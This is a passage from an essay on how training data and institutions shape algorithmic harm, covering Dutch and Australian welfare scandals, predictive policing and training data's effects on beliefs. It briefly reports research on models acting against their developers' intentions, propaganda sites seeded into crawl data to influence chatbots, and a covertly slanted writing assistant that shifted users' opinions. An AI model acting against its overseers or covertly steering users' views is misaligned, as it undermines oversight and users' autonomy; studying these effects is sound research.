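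An organization can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In 2020 Apple and Google limited how governments' contact-tracing apps could use phones, partly to protect privacy. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar objects that this decision belonged to public health authorities, whether or not the companies struck the right balance. He also considers an image generator trained only on pictures in the public domain, and asks whether professional artists who lost work to it would have a justified complaint. Any such complaint couldn't be about how the developer got the data.

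Elsewhere, Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell that power over them is being used legitimately. This makes training data matter again, because people can't check whether the office is pursuing the end it announced if they can't find out what the labels were.

### Who controls training data

In "Reduced, Reused and Recycled" (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster counted which datasets AI researchers used, based on records from the website Papers With Code. By June 2021, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Researchers working on the same task also relied on fewer datasets over time. Most of these datasets were free to download, so this is influence more than ownership, but it lets a few universities and companies define what counts as progress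 for everyone else.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data come from, published a broader count in December 2024. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video from 659 organizations in 67 countries. Organizations in North America and Europe produced 93% of the text. Those in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2% of the material in each medium.

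Public datasets are only part of the data used to train models. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers had also changed the questions. Training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. In November 2025 Longpre and others reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI were losing their share of downloads of open models to independent developers and Chinese companies. But in the same year, models whose makers published the weights but not the training data overtook fully open models for the first time. So more organizations now control widely used models, while outsiders can inspect the training data for fewer of them.

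Kasy compares the collection of such data to the enclosure of common land in England, which made farming more productive and many small farmers poorer. Autor accepts that a copied web page, unlike a fenced field, is still there for everyone, but finds this practically meaningless if a model trained on the page can replace the person who wrote it. Some websites have since restricted access. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, began blocking AI companies' crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Owners of large archives can charge for access. Reddit does so under a 2024 deal with Google, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, for posts that its users wrote for free. A new developer now has to pay for material that older companies had already copied, so restrictions aimed at AI companies may also protect the largest ones from competition.

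### A goal is also a column of labels

The institutional view treats a goal as something an organization has before anyone opens a dataset. But a programmer can train a model of this kind only toward something that somebody has recorded. Wang and colleagues list what each of their eight systems was supposed to predict and which recorded outcome took its place. Four of them show how large the difference can be:

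| System | Intended prediction | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, for courts | Risk before trial | New arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for a county | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| Navigate, for colleges | Dropping out | Varies, for example "enrollment until next fall" |
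| Upstart, for lenders | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |

A county that wants to protect children and one that only wants to predict its own caseload could both train on the foster-care column and get the same model, so we can't infer an organization's goal from the label it uses. We also can't predict what a model will do from the goal alone, because a hospital that sincerely wants to help its sickest patients will choose different people if its label is cost instead of illness.

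Supporters of the institutional view can answer that somebody chose the column, and that a powerful organization could have chosen another. That is true only where another column exists, and the hypothetical welfare office has none for underpayments. Its managers inherited their categories from earlier managers, and a new minister with better intentions would inherit them too. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats both the choice of problem and faults in the data as threats to the claim that a model predicts what its users need to know.

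Language models make the separation harder still. Tao (2026) points out in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* that Kasy's book concentrates on predictive AI and leaves open questions about systems that generate text or act on their own. During pre-training, nearly every developer of a text model minimizes the same number, the error in predicting the next piece of text, so a law requiring developers to disclose what they minimize would reveal almost nothing about how the models differ. Kasy told the Stone Center that AI won't take over by itself, because some human always picks the number it optimizes. But when Tice, Radmard and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, their model acted against its developers' intentions far less often, though the number it was trained to minimize stayed the same.

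## Do choices about data decide what happens to people?

If the power and measurement views are right about how much choices about data matter, an office that changes its data should treat people differently. On the institutional view, people will still be harmed after the data improve, and they can be harmed just as badly where nobody has trained a model. Governments have come close to testing these predictions on welfare claimants, mostly by accident. In each case, the harm could come from the records, the labels, the threshold, the office's rules or the conduct of its staff.

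### Rotterdam's list

Between 2017 and 2021, officials in the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank some 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. They investigated an average of about 1,000 of the top-ranked people a year, according to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), an account by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports of its own investigation. Some had to show bank statements, and others had home visits from inspectors who reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

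The city gave the journalists the model and accidentally left its training data in the code behind some charts. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* shows that the data represented the city badly. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those the city had checked at random. The city had found many of the others through anonymous tips or campaigns against one group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. If the tips mostly concerned women, a model could learn to link being a woman with fraud even if men cheated just as often. Only 52 of the 12,707 records were for people under 27, when about 880 should have been, yet age affected the score more than anything else did.

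The label was also flawed because it covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud, so someone who misread a letter in Dutch got the same label as a cheat. People whose records showed poor Dutch were then about twice as likely to end up in the high-risk group. Caseworkers' written comments entered the model only as a 1 for any comment and a 0 for none. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023, reprinted from WIRED) points out that "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

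To find out what the model had learned, the journalists changed one characteristic at a time. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815 on a list where the riskiest person is number 30,000. Changing his sex to female added 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134, a recent breakup after a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. Together, these changes moved the person to 28,717, past the 27,000 mark where people risked an investigation. The test shows that these traits raised the model's estimate of risk. The journalists couldn't use it to check whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city withheld the labels.

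Better data would have changed the order of the list, but it might not have changed much else. According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find 21 offenders per 100 people, the model would find about 32. Roughly 680 of 1,000 investigations would then still find nothing wrong, compared with 790 under random selection. The city also investigated the people ranked highest, and some people would rank highest even if everyone on the list became more honest. The model had no part in the policy of making home visits.

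Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021. *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, later rebuilt the system on artificial records. It found that reweighting reduced the gaps between groups, but that small changes in method could alter the result considerably. Amsterdam tried reweighting on real applicants.

### Amsterdam changes the weights

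Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, none of which was gender, nationality or age. If an application scored above 0.56, an investigator looked into it.

The city wanted to spread mistaken investigations evenly, so it measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In a first test, investigators rechecked the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. The model had wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. People with a non-Western nationality were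 almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. These differences appeared even though the city had left nationality out of the data.

The city then reweighted the training data. In the standard version of this method, each record gets the weight

(share of records in the group × share of records with the label) / share of records with both.

Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and past investigators found 50 of the first group and 60 of the second worth investigating. The weights come out as follows:

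| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.13 | 45 |

Both groups now have a rate of 55%, so the model is less likely to learn to use traits that merely correlate with a non-Western nationality. All records and labels stay the same.

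On the test applications, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Between June and August 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, with real consequences. In this trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications with errors.

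Some of this probably happened because the training data made the scores too high for the threshold. More than half of the training records carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have corrected the number of investigations. No one has found as simple an explanation for the reversed bias, though chance may have contributed because there were so few applications.

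Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review, that the city had in effect chosen the caseworkers' bias without making a decision about it.

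Amsterdam's experience is evidence that data choices matter, since putting different weights on the same records changed whom the model flagged. It also gives reason to doubt repairs, because a careful team with outside advice couldn't get a result that lasted from the test to the pilot. But a single three-month pilot can't show that no repair would last, and the project's manager wanted another year to try.

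Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council said the whole experiment should stop, but the city carried on. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Amsterdam had chosen what to look for before anyone measured bias, as had the invented welfare office with no column for underpayments.

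### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefits, according to the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Pulitzer Center reports that over six years, the tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Many fell into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

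The tax office used a model to pick out applications for manual review. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch, and the authority's statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, concludes that the office didn't need this information. The ministry later told parliament about a second input of this kind, the age of a person's citizen service number, in a letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's gazette. Someone who moves to the country as an adult has a newer number than someone of the same age who was born there. In the same letter, the ministry revealed that officials had also passed the scores to other fraud investigations.

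A score could put a parent under suspicion, but a rule determined what the suspicion cost. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,000, and a parent can prove having paid only €1,500 of the other €2,000. If the state covers five-sixths of the proven costs, the parent is entitled to

5/6 × €11,500 = €9,583,

and owes €417. For years the tax office demanded the whole €10,000 in such cases, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Officials also labeled many parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. No model had to learn from that label for it to do harm.

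Removing nationality from the model would probably have changed which parents came under suspicion, but a parent who was €500 short would still have owed €10,000. The model's part in choosing the parents is also uncertain, since officials investigated all the customers of particular childcare agencies as well. According to BTW Media's summary, the 2024 parliamentary inquiry *Blind voor mens en recht* blamed politicians, lawmakers, agencies and courts together. This evidence favors the institutional view of why the punishment was so harsh. That view is weaker at explaining why the punishment fell so heavily on migrants, which was obviously due partly to the use of nationality.

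The data protection authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. It later added a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered more than childcare, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The model had been out of use since July 2020, according to an earlier letter in Officiële bekendmakingen.

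Repairing the harm has taken much longer. Recognized victims receive at least €30,000, but officials ignored internal warnings that they were recognizing the wrong people. At least 20,000 parents received the money wrongly, according to NRC newspaper sources cited in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), and this delayed help for others. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 one foundation that handles claims for further damages was settling about 300 a month, but needed to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have raised the ruling in parliament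 in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule to look for welfare recipients who had reported too little income. It had no training data, labels or learned model. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. A computer took a person's income for the year from the tax office, averaged it over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that it was wrong or face a demand for repayment.

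A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. The computer averages the total over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The student then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all, even though the tax record and the student's reports are both correct.

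The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). People told the court about severe anxiety and suicides in their families. To disprove a debt, recipients had to find payslips and bank statements that could be years old.

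Robodebt shows that an agency can do enormous harm without training data, as the institutional view predicts. But the averaging was still a choice about data, because the government used an average in place of fortnightly earnings it hadn't collected. The court case allows a rough comparison. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in it had debts that officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information. These people dealt with the same agency, and many had received the same kind of letter, but the judge thought their claims for repayment would probably fail because the income information was accurate. The others could have owed nothing if the agency had used a different record of their income.

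Officials' conduct explains why the rule survived. In 2014 the social services department had advised that using averages in this way might not be lawful, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging. The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful and preferred "a stuff-up" to a conspiracy as the explanation. Five years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corruption.

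The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million. After a public inquiry uncovered new evidence, a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The payments are due by the end of the year and will be tax free under planned laws, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

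### Feedback loops in policing

Robodebt's rule never changed in response to its results. A model that an office retrains on its own findings can get worse over time. In the invented welfare office, districts A and B had equal fraud rates, and dividing the checks in proportion to recorded fraud froze whatever split the office began with. If the rates differ slightly, the split no longer stays put. Let 11% of households in A commit fraud and 10% in B, and start with 500 checks in each. Each year's records then multiply the ratio of checks by 1.1:

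checks in A / checks in B after t years = 1.1^t.

After ten years the ratio is 2.6, so A gets 72% of the checks although its fraud rate is only a tenth higher. Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a similar result for police patrols in "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" (2018). To correct for this, they give a crime less weight in the data if police were likely to be in the area anyway. For the welfare office, this amounts to dividing the frauds found by the number of households checked.

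In "To Predict and Serve?" (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, through a published version of PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen. For every day of 2011, they worked out which small squares of the city police would have targeted. They also estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city.

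Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few mostly nonwhite, low-income neighborhoods. The software would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. These extra records raised the predictions for the targeted squares further above those for the rest of the city.

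Oakland's police never used the software in this way, and the 20% was an assumption. PredPol's makers objected that they based predictions on crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and not on drug arrests. Victims' reports depend less on where police patrol, so the loop should be weaker. But in a 2021 simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues found that police would overlook some districts with a lot of crime because victims there reported less of it.

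In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues published results from a randomized trial in Los Angeles. On some days police patrolled places chosen by the software, and on others places chosen by human analysts. The racial makeup of the people they arrested was about the same on both kinds of days. So the software wasn't noticeably worse than the analysts, who might have had the same bias.

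A feedback loop also needs officers who follow the predictions. In 2023 the news site The Markup compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found fewer than 100 matches. The police there said they had hardly used the software. The criminologist Marc Schuilenburg says in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The limits of predictive policing* that if a system names sixty high-risk people, the police can't post an officer at every door. Police forces have still kept building models. Avon and Somerset Police in England made at least 23, including one to predict who might commit burglary, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*.

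### France and Sweden

Random checks are the best defense against such loops, but the French case suggests that they don't prevent a model from giving disadvantaged people higher risk scores. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, uses risk scores to choose which households to inspect. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that obtained the code of earlier versions, reported in 2023 that the fund had trained the model on randomly chosen files. The score still rose for people with low incomes and for some disabled people who worked.

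Random selection can't prevent this if poor people's files really contain more overpayments. People with irregular work have to report every change in income under complicated rules, so they have more chances to make mistakes. The model may then predict errors accurately, and the remedy would be simpler rules. In October 2024, fifteen organizations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, arguing that it was discriminatory. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

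In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a model that chose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefits for looking after a sick child. They could compare its choices with a random sample of claims. In 2024 they reported that it disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes, including many who had done nothing wrong. The benefits agency stopped using the model in 2025, while the data protection authority was examining it. Unlike in France, critics had measured evidence that the model was often wrong about particular groups.

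### One tool for many employers

Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, arguing that its tools learned from employers' existing workforces and so repeated the employers' preferences. Workday denies discriminating and says that employers make the decisions.

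In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join Derek Mobley's age discrimination claim against Workday. The company had told the court that its software turned down 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the claim. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, so it is not evidence about the training data. But when many employers use the same software, a fault in it could hurt an applicant's chances at all of them.

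Laboratory experiments more clearly separate the effects of a model from the effects of how it is used. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked several leading language models to judge job applicants. In a simple test, the models treated applicants of different races and genders about equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, the models favored Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. The training data were the same in both tests, so the added details must have brought out the difference. The researchers could remove most of it by altering the models' internal representations of race and gender, without retraining them.

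### Linked databases and immigration enforcement

A system can be dangerous to the people in it because its data are accurate. In April 2025, the IRS, the US tax agency, agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for. The officers asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS found matches for about 47,000, fewer than 4%. A federal judge blocked further transfers in November 2025.

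Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and they had long been told that the IRS would keep the information confidential. A better match rate would have helped officers find more of them. It would also have reduced the risk that officers went to the wrong house, but it wouldn't have protected the people they identified correctly. The same records the taxpayers had filed were now available to different people for a different purpose.

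Also in April 2025, the Social Security Administration entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its database of dead people. Banks and employers rely on that database, and officials wanted to make the immigrants' lives so difficult that they would leave the country. An auditor could have detected the false entries at once, but officials had made them deliberately.

### When automation helped

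Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that falsely accused some 40,000 people of fraud, partly because it spread their earnings evenly over time, as Robodebt did. The state has also used automation to give people something they were entitled to.

A criminal record can keep someone from getting a job or a home long after the sentence has ended. Michigan law let many people have old convictions set aside, but they had to apply, provide fingerprints and go before a judge. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in a 2020 study that only 6.5% of eligible people succeeded within five years. Since April 2023, state computers have searched the records and set aside eligible convictions without an application. More than a million people were expected to benefit.

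Lawmakers had also made more convictions eligible, so automation was not the only cause. The system also depends on old court records and may miss people whose records are incomplete. Like Robodebt, it uses a fixed rule and linked government databases. The main difference is that Robodebt made people in Australia prove that they owed nothing, whereas eligible people in Michigan no longer have to ask for their convictions to be cleared.

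A pandemic loan program gives cleaner evidence on the effects of replacing human judgment. The US government guaranteed the loans, so banks had little reason to worry about who would repay. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found in a 2024 study that small banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their procedures, and that the increase was largest in places with more racial prejudice. Staff discretion had probably prevented some of these businesses from getting loans.

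### How the three views fare

The cases are easier to compare if we ask what a better dataset could and could not have changed in each.

| Case | What better data could have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Who stood near the top of the list | Investigating people from the top, and intrusive home visits |
| Amsterdam | Which groups the model wrongly flagged | Looking for errors in applications and not for people who hadn't applied |
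| Dutch childcare benefits | Which parents came under suspicion | Repaying a year's benefit after a small shortfall |
| Robodebt | Whether many of the debts existed | Making recipients disprove a debt |
| IRS addresses | How often officers went to the wrong address | Using tax records to find immigrants |

The middle column gives the measurement view its strongest support. Data often determined whom an office suspected, and in Australia they determined whether there was anything to repay. Supporters of this view can also note that Amsterdam measured its own model, found the new bias within months and stopped, while Robodebt ran for four years. But a measurement protects people only if the office acts on it. Rotterdam, by its own account, never ran the test for unequal treatment that its code contained.

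The institutional view explains most of the right-hand column, and Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system support its prediction that harm can occur without training data. A stronger version holds that data mainly help an organization do what it already wanted. This fits the tax addresses well but fits Amsterdam badly, since the city wanted and paid for a fair model and still got a biased one.

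The power view best explains why these offices searched so hard for overpaid claimants and so little for people who had missed out on benefits. It has the least direct evidence, though, because nobody in these cases let claimants choose the label and then compared the results. Amsterdam's Participation Council came closest, since it could remove a variable, but it couldn't change what the city was trying to predict.

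## Do training data change what people believe about the world?

Lukes counted the shaping of beliefs as a form of power. The welfare and policing cases offer little evidence of this, because an office can investigate people without changing anyone's beliefs. Training data could change beliefs indirectly. Suppose a company trains an image generator on a photo collection that contains too few female engineers. The generator draws engineers as men, and a student who sees the drawings comes to think that women rarely become engineers.

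Any step in this chain can fail. The photos may match the real workforce, the company may tune the generator to draw more women, or the student may not treat drawings as evidence about jobs. Researchers therefore have to compare the data with the world, the model with its data, and people who used the model with people who didn't. Most studies make only one or two of these comparisons.

### Women in online images

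In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the gender balance of occupations in Google Images with that of the American workforce. They took 3,495 categories of people, such as "nurse" and "neighbor", from WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's person categories. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each category and paid workers to judge the gender of the faces. Each category got a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match to official statistics, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce (54% male) and 0.15 in the pictures (57.5% male).

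That is a modest exaggeration, though it hides errors in opposite directions. Categories that lean female looked more female in pictures than in news text, and categories that lean male looked more male. The news text averaged zero for these occupations, which is less male than the real workforce, so it was also wrong by the census standard, but in a direction many readers would prefer. The text scores are also harder to interpret because they measure how closely a job title is associated with words like "she" and "he", not the proportion of women or men.

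Age offers a firmer standard, because a person's birth date is a matter of fact. Women and men in the American workforce are about the same age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. In UTK, a set of photographs made for training face software, the gap was 5.1 years.

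IMDb's pictures of young actresses may accurately reflect a film industry that prefers young women. The sales industry is a better example of distortion. Women there were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. The researchers also say that the age gap is starkest in high-status jobs, but the correlations are weak, at 0.08 with status and 0.11 with earnings, so each factor explains about 1% of the variation or less.

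### Stereotypes in ChatGPT's résumés

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan also tested whether a language model repeats the age stereotype. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, supplying a woman's name for half and a man's name for the rest. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience.

ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, but each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or about 1.2 points more over thirty years. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model did not give women lower scores at every age.

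The experiment doesn't show whether the stereotype came from ChatGPT's pre-training or post-training. To find out, a researcher has to change the training data and keep everything else the same.

### State media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with Chinese state news. The state news consisted of about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

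About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this material.

AI companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models themselves. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a share at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

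To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained copies of it further on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages, then gave every copy the same kind of English post-training. They asked each copy 144 questions about China and checked whether its answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra text made no difference, the copy's answer should be more favorable about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favorable almost 80% of the time for questions in Chinese.

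The other collections had the same effect, but it was weaker. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy. Because the comparison articles covered similar events, subject matter alone can't explain the difference.

This is the strongest evidence that training data shape what a model says about politics. However, the 80% figure measures how often answers became more favorable, not by how much. The effect would probably also be smaller if a developer scattered the same articles through an enormous dataset instead of giving them in a concentrated dose to a model that knows little Chinese. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge not knowing how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

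Commercial models show the pattern the experiment predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models also tended to give more favorable answers about a government in its own language if the press there was less free. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about politics for other reasons.

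Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated several of the tests on current models. Press freedom still correlated strongly and negatively with pro-government answers (−0.89), and the newer models had memorized far more of the state media phrases.

Chinese officials scripted those articles for newspaper readers, not chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly targets chatbots, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by the research group DFRLab. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use to train AI models.

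The evidence that this works is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of the answers in their test repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network, mostly on questions that better sources hadn't covered. Chatbots can also find these pages by searching the web while they answer, so neither test isolates the effect of training data.

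### Beliefs after searching for pictures

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues also tested whether skewed pictures affect the people who see them. In their 2024 study, 423 Americans searched Google. Some looked for pictures of occupations, others looked for descriptions of occupations in the news, and a control group looked for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, again from −1 to 1.

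People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. Reading news descriptions made no detectable difference. The effect of pictures was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which was rated −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures.

Participants gave each rating just after choosing a picture, so the ratings may reflect what was on their minds more than settled beliefs. They also took a test of how quickly they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. Those who had searched for pictures showed more bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later, but in the immediate test they didn't differ significantly from those who had read text. The researchers call these test results only suggestive because psychologists dispute the test's reliability. *When Stereotypes GTG*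 (2024), a paper on predictive text, cites earlier research in which such biases shifted briefly but were hard to change in any meaningful way.

In the 2025 study, 459 people estimated the average age of people in an occupation. In the control group, people guessed 2.15 years lower if they thought the occupation was mostly female. Among those who had searched for pictures online, the gap between people who uploaded a picture of a woman and people who uploaded one of a man was 0.84 years wider than the control group's gap. Online pictures seem to have strengthened a stereotype that people already held. But participants chose their own pictures, so some who already imagined young women in a job may have picked a picture to match.

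### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society as those who wrote without help. A critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few participants accepted every suggestion, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without using any.

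In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.22. If answers followed a bell curve, that would put about 59% of the assisted group above the average of the unassisted group. For the critical assistant, d was 0.19. Most people didn't notice the slant. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

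The researchers asked participants only at the end what they had thought before the task, and the assistant seems to have slightly affected even these recollections. Some people may therefore have changed their minds without realizing it. But everyone answered the survey in the same session as the task, so the study can't show whether the new opinions lasted. The assistant was also far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot, and its slant came from instructions, not from training data.

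*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments of this kind, with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This included people who hadn't accepted any of the suggestions, and a warning that the AI might make mistakes didn't reduce the effect. Mor Naaman, who led the research, told the magazine that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. However, the experiments measured stated opinions, which may be easier to change than votes.

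*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for how suggestions can influence people who think they are in control. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from ideas that a biased assistant had suggested. This resembles the power to control an agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz described. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, so it supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

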